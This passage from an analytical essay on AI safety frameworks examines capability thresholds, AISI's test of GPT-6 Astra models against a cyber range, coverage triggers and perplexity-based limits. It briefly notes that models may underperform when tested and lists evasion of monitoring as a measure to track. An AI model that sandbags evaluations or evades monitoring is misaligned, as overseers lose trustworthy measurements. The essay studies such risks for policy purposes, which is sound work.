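Astra would miss an 80% requirement at every level of difficulty, though OpenAI had good reason to take the model's abilities seriously. A few impressive successes can support a finding that a model has crossed the Critical threshold, which concerns what the model *can* do, whereas a coverage threshold depends on how widely it succeeds. Irregular also reports that Astra solved 20 of 22 smaller challenges (91%) at least once, but this is a pass@k measure, which ignores how often the model failed.

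### What one network can show

Three months after the verdict, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published another test, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The two models attacked Zero Energy, AISI's hardest cyber range (a simulated company network built for testing). Both models compromised the network in every completed run, without human help. AISI sees the results as evidence that cyber capability has advanced rapidly since April 2026.

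EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs, and GPT-6 Astra in 11 before an unrelated fault stopped its twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. If the runs were independent, 12 successes out of 12 would make us 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds on the test network at least 78% of the time, which is just too low to confirm an 80% pass mark.

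We can infer much less about other networks from the runs, because the test covers only one network. Even if AISI had drawn Zero Energy at random from all hardened company networks, succeeding on that one network would make us 95% confident only that the model can compromise at least 5% of them. AISI built the network deliberately, so even this calculation doesn't strictly apply.

The result is still informative, partly because Zero Energy separates the models the same way OpenAI's ratings do. The model rated High failed every time, and the two rated Critical never failed in a completed run. Zero Energy also has no planted route in, so the models had to find their own. This is directly relevant to the word "novel" in OpenAI's second condition. An earlier range, The Last Ones, simulated a small and weakly defended network.

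It is less clear how far the result supports "hardened". Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Someone who thinks a hardened target must include people who respond to an attack could accept every result and still conclude that the test only showed the model succeeding against a "reasonably hardened" target, the wording of the High level.

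AISI also switched off the models' safeguards, so the public version may not be able to do the same. Switching them off is still reasonable in a test of ability. OpenAI's own framework calls for tests on versions that almost never refuse, because a determined attacker may find a way around the refusals.

The absence of defenders affects what success rate should count as a pass, as well as the setting. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168 a run, so an attacker could afford many attempts. On a network where the model succeeded 20% of the time, ten independent attempts would cost about $1,700 and have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. If defenders were present, a failed attempt might alert them and ruin the next nine, so the success rate on the first attempt would matter most.

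The meaning of "solve" has changed between AISI's tests. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to solve The Last Ones, having done so in three of ten attempts and completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. With a pass mark of 80%, Mythos Preview would not have covered that network. The Zero Energy result was enough for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre to tell organisations to reassess their resilience now, according to Constantin (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

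### Judgement against fixed scores

Outside reviewers have mostly wanted thresholds that are easier to measure. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* called the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It also objected that OpenAI had not worked out how to respond to Critical capabilities. This became a problem in August 2026, when OpenAI had to design safeguards for Critical capabilities while a possibly Critical model was already in training.

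In late 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, scored twelve companies' frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. The companies generally had not set numerical limits on the risk they would accept, or capability thresholds at which they would pause development.

Developers have reasons to prefer judgement to a fixed test score. Google acknowledges that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" because the science is still developing. OpenAI treats any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities, since people keep finding tools and methods that improve its performance. A model that scores just below a fixed threshold in March could exceed it in June without further training. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it said its preset levels had been more ambiguous than it expected,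 because tests often could neither rule out a dangerous ability nor prove it.

Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench shows why a score needs interpretation. Under a fixed rule, 100% would have counted as crossing the threshold, even though the model might have remembered some of the answers. OpenAI's experts doubted the score and built a newer test. Their judgement also made the company more cautious in this case, because OpenAI began restricting work on Astra before it had proof that the model was Critical.

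But the same freedom would let a company explain away an inconvenient high score. An outsider can't easily tell whether it has done so, because the company writes the threshold, chooses the tests, keeps the warning scores private and interprets the results. OpenAI may consult independent experts, but its leadership makes the final decision.

Developers could rely on judgement with less secrecy. Before testing a model, a developer could publish the types of system it will use, the number of attempts, the required success rate, and its own estimate of how many systems count as "many". Its experts could still overrule the result if they found a contaminated benchmark or a broken test, but they would have to explain why. Some details would have to stay private, since a public list of test problems could end up in training data and a list of target systems could help attackers. An outside body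 such as AISI could hold those details and confirm afterwards that the developer hadn't changed them.

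## Is broad coverage the right trigger for safeguards?

A developer that published its tasks, settings and success rates before testing could turn them into a coverage trigger by promising to put safeguards in place once a model covers a stated share of the tasks in a stated share of the settings.

Setting the trigger in advance gives people time to prepare. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, points out that defences against biological and cyber attacks can take a long time to build. It also warns that without fixed thresholds, companies may make safety decisions case by case.

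Outsiders could check a coverage trigger more easily than most existing thresholds. *Towards Frontier Safety Policies 'Plus'* (Pistillo, 2025) reviews complaints that reasonable observers could disagree about phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance", which OpenAI used in an early policy. The British government has recommended thresholds on which several observers with the same information would agree. A coverage trigger meets that standard only if it includes the task list, the weights, the pass mark and the aggregation rule. Given only the two percentages, observers could reach opposite verdicts on the ten-by-ten grid of chores and homes.

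Coverage also tracks usefulness. People will rely more on a system that can do more jobs in more places, so a hidden fault in it could cause more damage. A company that tells customers its system can do 80% of office work would also find it awkward to tell a regulator 50%, unless it used a different list of tasks.

### Harms that need only one success

Some harms require a system to succeed at only one task in one setting. The Frontier Model Forum gives the example of a system that can clearly explain how to make a lethal, easily transmitted pathogen. If this were one of 1,000 equally weighted tasks, a system that could do it and nothing else would cover 0.1% of the list.

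The share of settings can be just as misleading, because an attacker can choose the target, while a customer needs a robot to work in her own home. A model that can break into only 2% of company networks falls far short of an 80% threshold, but an attacker who tried it on 1,000 networks could expect to get into about 20.

Current models already show this gap. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest test network in all 12 runs, but it didn't finish any of the tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work to the standard expected of employees.

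The best reply to this objection is to keep the grid but change the rule. The developer can list the dangerous tasks separately and act as soon as a model reaches the pass mark on any one of them in any realistic setting. The pass mark should be low if an attacker can try repeatedly. This rule is sensible, but it no longer depends on breadth, so adopting it means accepting the objection.

Breadth still matters for dangers that grow with the amount of work AI does. For example, if AI carries out most of a laboratory's research, people may not be able to supervise all of it. A developer therefore needs both kinds of trigger. It shouldn't assume a model is safe just because the model can't do one step of an attack, since a person may be able to do that step.

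### The tasks that hold up the rest

Broad coverage can also have less effect than one might expect. If people still do 20% of research at the old pace, research can become at most five times as fast, even if AI does the other 80% instantly. If AI does that 80% ten times as fast, research becomes only 3.6 times as fast. This is Amdahl's law, the same arithmetic that converted OpenAI's fivefold speed-up into a share of work.

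| Share of working time that AI makes instant | Maximum speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 80% | 5 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

On this view, an 80% trigger is reached well before the largest effects, which come from the last few percentage points of coverage. There is some evidence that unfinished parts delay whole jobs. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that the best coding agents pass nearly two thirds of the individual tests on SWE-CoWork, a benchmark set in a simulated company, but fully complete only eight of its 101 tasks.

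Even so, a fivefold speed-up would fit ten years of AI research into two, and safety work might not keep up. The limit also assumes that every project needs the same mix of work as before, which is doubtful for research. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks deciding which of 20 designs to test, because each one takes weeks to program. If programming becomes instant, she can test all 20 and spend much less time deciding.

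Economists describe how easily one kind of work can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 0, the two kinds of work are needed in fixed proportions. If it is 0.5, making one kind 10% cheaper relative to the other raises its relative use by about 5%. In the standard model with a constant σ between 0 and 1, if AI makes a share f of the work free and people move to the rest, the maximum speed-up is

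(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

When f is 80%, the limit is 5 if σ is 0, about 7.5 if σ is 0.2, and 25 if σ is 0.5. As σ approaches 1, the limit disappears.

AI research probably has a σ above 0, since much of it consists of trying variations in software. A contributor to a discussion on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also expects that people whose work speeds up will do more of other kinds of work. But testing 20 designs takes about 20 times as much computing power as testing one, and someone still has to interpret the results. The fivefold limit is therefore too low to treat as a guarantee, though it is hard to say by how much.

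This uncertainty is a reason to measure the pace of research as well as AI's share of it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular measurements of how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power. The first measurement resembles coverage, and by the formula, a share of 80% could mean a fivefold speed-up or a much larger one.

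### Training for the list

Developers can train a model for any list of tasks they know, and a fixed test stops distinguishing between models as their scores approach the maximum. The newsletter Understanding AI traces this on the multiple-choice test MMLU, where GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 scored 86.4% in 2023. Models would have crossed an 80% threshold between those two releases, and it would not have helped distinguish later models. They might never have crossed a 95% threshold, because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors.

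Training specifically for the listed tasks is less of a concern when the threshold triggers safeguards than when it marks a milestone. A robot maker that wants to announce 80/80 has a reason to train for them, but a developer that would have to pay for safeguards has little reason to, because it benefits from a low score. If it trains for them anyway, the trigger will go off too early, which is usually less dangerous than going off too late.

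A score that is too low would be more worrying. A developer could avoid training the system on the listed skills, or test it with poor tools. A system may also underperform when tested. An outside body can reduce the first two problems by keeping some tasks private, replacing them regularly and choosing the tools itself.

### A verdict that comes too late

Cornelißen reports METR's estimate that the length of tasks AI agents can complete with 50% reliability is doubling about every 3.6 months. If a developer tests its models every three months and then needs six months to build safeguards, the safeguards could arrive as late as nine months after a model crosses the threshold. At that rate, task length would have grown 5.7-fold by then.

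A warning level below the threshold can give developers time to build safeguards before the threshold is reached, as Google's alert thresholds are meant to do. If the threshold is T, coverage rises by g percentage points a month, and safeguards take L months to build, the warning level should be T − gL.

The right warning level depends on how fast coverage is rising. In Playground's figures for robot benchmarks, coverage rose by eight points in a year, then by 18 points in about three months. For a threshold of 80% and a lead time of six months, the warning level would be 76% at the slower pace and 44% at the faster one. The best policy had reached 43% by late November 2026. If a developer set its warning level at 76% and coverage then rose at the faster pace, it would have less than a month to prepare before coverage reached the threshold.

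The developer can also look for abilities that tend to come before the dangerous one. Pistillo recommends that standards bodies agree on a list of these "precursory capabilities" for all companies to use. For automated research, one might be the ability to run a planned experiment without help, which a model could acquire before it can plan a good one. These abilities could appear while overall coverage is still low, but they are useful as warnings only if the dangerous ability depends on them.

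Some models will reach a low warning level but never cross the threshold. Reaching that level should therefore lead to modest steps, such as testing more often and starting work on the safeguards, rather than a halt to training.

### Who should have to prove what?

The cost of each mistake affects how much evidence to require. Let p be the probability that a model has crossed the threshold, M the cost of missing a real crossing and F the cost of a false alarm. Acting has the lower expected cost if

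p > F / (F + M)

If a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act once the probability of a crossing exceeds 10%, or 1% if it is 99 times as bad.

When M is much larger than F, the developer should therefore have to show that its model is below the threshold. For a commercial claim, the developer should have to show that its model meets the threshold. If a robot passes in 25 of 30 homes, the result is in the undecided range, so its maker shouldn't advertise 80/80 but should still install any safeguards tied to it. These decisions are consistent because advertising a robot that falls short and leaving a capable robot without safeguards have different consequences.

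False alarms can be harmful, though. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes OpenAI as saying that it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". A long, unnecessary pause would also delay benefits to the public. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's chief executive and president, credit AI with helping to find treatments and defend against cyber attacks. Frequent false alarms could also make people stop taking the trigger seriously. With a cut-off of 10%, nine in ten alarms for models right at the cut-off would be false.

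False alarms would do less damage if developers matched their response to the evidence, so that a 10% probability led to tighter security and only a much higher one led to a pause. It would also help if all leading developers adopted the same trigger, since much of the damage from a pause comes from rivals that carry on. OpenAI makes this argument for shared limits. A developer also shouldn't choose the ratio of F to M alone, because it bears much of the losses from a false alarm, while other people would suffer most of the harm from a missed crossing.

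The burden of proof is only fair if the developer knows what would meet it. Zach Stein-Perlman, in a comment on *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026), argues that we don't know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume after a pause, even if it is. If that's right, requiring such evidence could turn a temporary pause into an indefinite one. Some people would welcome that, but policymakers should make the choice openly. They can do so by stating, along with the trigger, what evidence would end the pause.

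### Compute, estimated risk and safety cases

Training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, is the simplest alternative to coverage. A developer can estimate it before training begins. But the Frontier Model Forum considers it at best an initial filter, because some small models are dangerous and some large ones are harmless.

Better software is making compute a weaker indicator of capability. Epoch AI points out that developers can now reach the same capability with less compute, and reports that GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5. Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 that it had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A trigger at that level would have missed those models, including some that advanced the frontier.

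A risk threshold instead limits the estimated probability and severity of harm. This is the most direct approach, and it can account for defences as well as the model's abilities. Aviation regulators, for example, limit the chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour. However, they have long records of flights and known kinds of failure. The Frontier Model Forum considers such estimates much harder for AI, which has little relevant history and may fail in new ways. A developer could also make its estimate look precise by multiplying several guesses.

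A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can cover what a single score leaves out, such as how well the safeguards work and who will have access. It also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Pistillo wants companies to commit to writing safety cases at set points in development and to revise their policies as the cases reveal problems.

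The weakness of a safety case is that someone has to judge its argument. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a limit on a definite measurement. Something else also has to determine when the developer must write a safety case. Coverage could be that trigger, with the developer required to produce a safety case when its model reached the threshold and an outside reviewer deciding whether the case was good enough.

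### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In November 2026, OpenAI proposed limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Developers then measure its predictions on text that they kept out of the training data. The log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln q(xᵢ)

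where N is the number of tokens and q(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L, and lower is better. A log-perplexity of 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.1, so the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Researchers also call log-perplexity "pretraining loss".

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published company figures on 22 November showing that log-perplexity on OpenAI's own code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model. He proposed "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", which developers would not cross until they had reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

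Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They want limits on how far AI may exceed people's abilities, and they want developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. Constantin notes that they didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

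Perplexity has some advantages over coverage. It doesn't need a task list or a pass mark, and it has stayed informative for years while models have outgrown many benchmarks. It can also show when progress speeds up or slows down. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's log-perplexity has fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 to 2025. Pachocki expects new transformative abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 2.7 years at the old pace but less than five months at the new one. The acceleration may be partly an artefact, because OpenAI tested on a small amount of text, though Mowshowitz doubts this in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026).

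Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity doesn't show what tasks a model can do, that it misses improvements made after pretraining, and that nobody knows how low it can go. Scores from different companies also aren't directly comparable. Davidmanheim explains that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word, which lowers its perplexity per token. If two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 800, the one that splits it into 1,000 tokens has a loss of 0.80 per token, and the one that splits it into 1,300 has a loss of 0.62. Dividing by the number of characters instead would fix this, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily create a shared test text.

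### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he welcomes shared measurements but finds three drawbacks in using pretraining loss as a limit.

First, it misses gains from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which developers reward a model for good results on tasks such as solving problems and writing code. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) gives the figures. The capability scores come from Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks.

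| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed the more capable o3. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Low loss therefore suggests that a model is at least fairly capable, but high loss doesn't show that it is weak. A trigger based on low loss could miss a dangerous model, which is what a trigger is meant to prevent.

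Kaplan also objects that the measure is easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a developer could change its training methods in a way that worsens the loss without weakening the model, at almost no cost. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing that letter. Auditors would notice this trick, but might miss subtler ones unless they could inspect the training data and code. They might also need to train the model a little further to reveal abilities the developer had hidden.

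Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of models acting against people's intentions. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

These are strong objections to a limit based only on loss, but Pachocki had proposed using "other measurements" too. Larsen and colleagues agree that the limit would be incomplete but still think it would do more good than harm. They are more concerned that companies would keep discovering better training methods during a pause, a problem that *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) also raises. If the limit were then lifted or broken, capabilities could jump. Larsen and colleagues would therefore also restrict the build-up of unused methods.

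Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside auditors working inside the companies would check the figures. The capability score would capture what reinforcement learning adds, but because it is an average, it could hide a dangerous strength in one area. The research measure comes closest to the danger that a coverage trigger for automated research is meant to catch. With it, nobody has to guess how much the uncovered tasks slow research down, but like OpenAI's speed condition, it is a lagging indicator.

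| Trigger | Earliest measurement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Before training | Misses capable models that were cheap to train |
| Perplexity | During pretraining | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
| Coverage | When a version is ready to test | Misses harms that need only one task |
| Estimated risk | When evidence on abilities and defences exists | Too little data for reliable estimates |
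| Safety case | When the developer has evidence of safety | Depends on who judges it |

Since these measurements become available at different times, a developer can use several of them. Planned compute and perplexity can help it decide which models to test early and often. For weapons and cyber attacks, a single dangerous success can be enough to set off separate triggers. Coverage works best for automated research, where the developer can list its own teams' work and test a model on it. If a model reached the warning level, the developer would have to start writing a safety case, and the model could not take over more of the research until outside reviewers had accepted that case.
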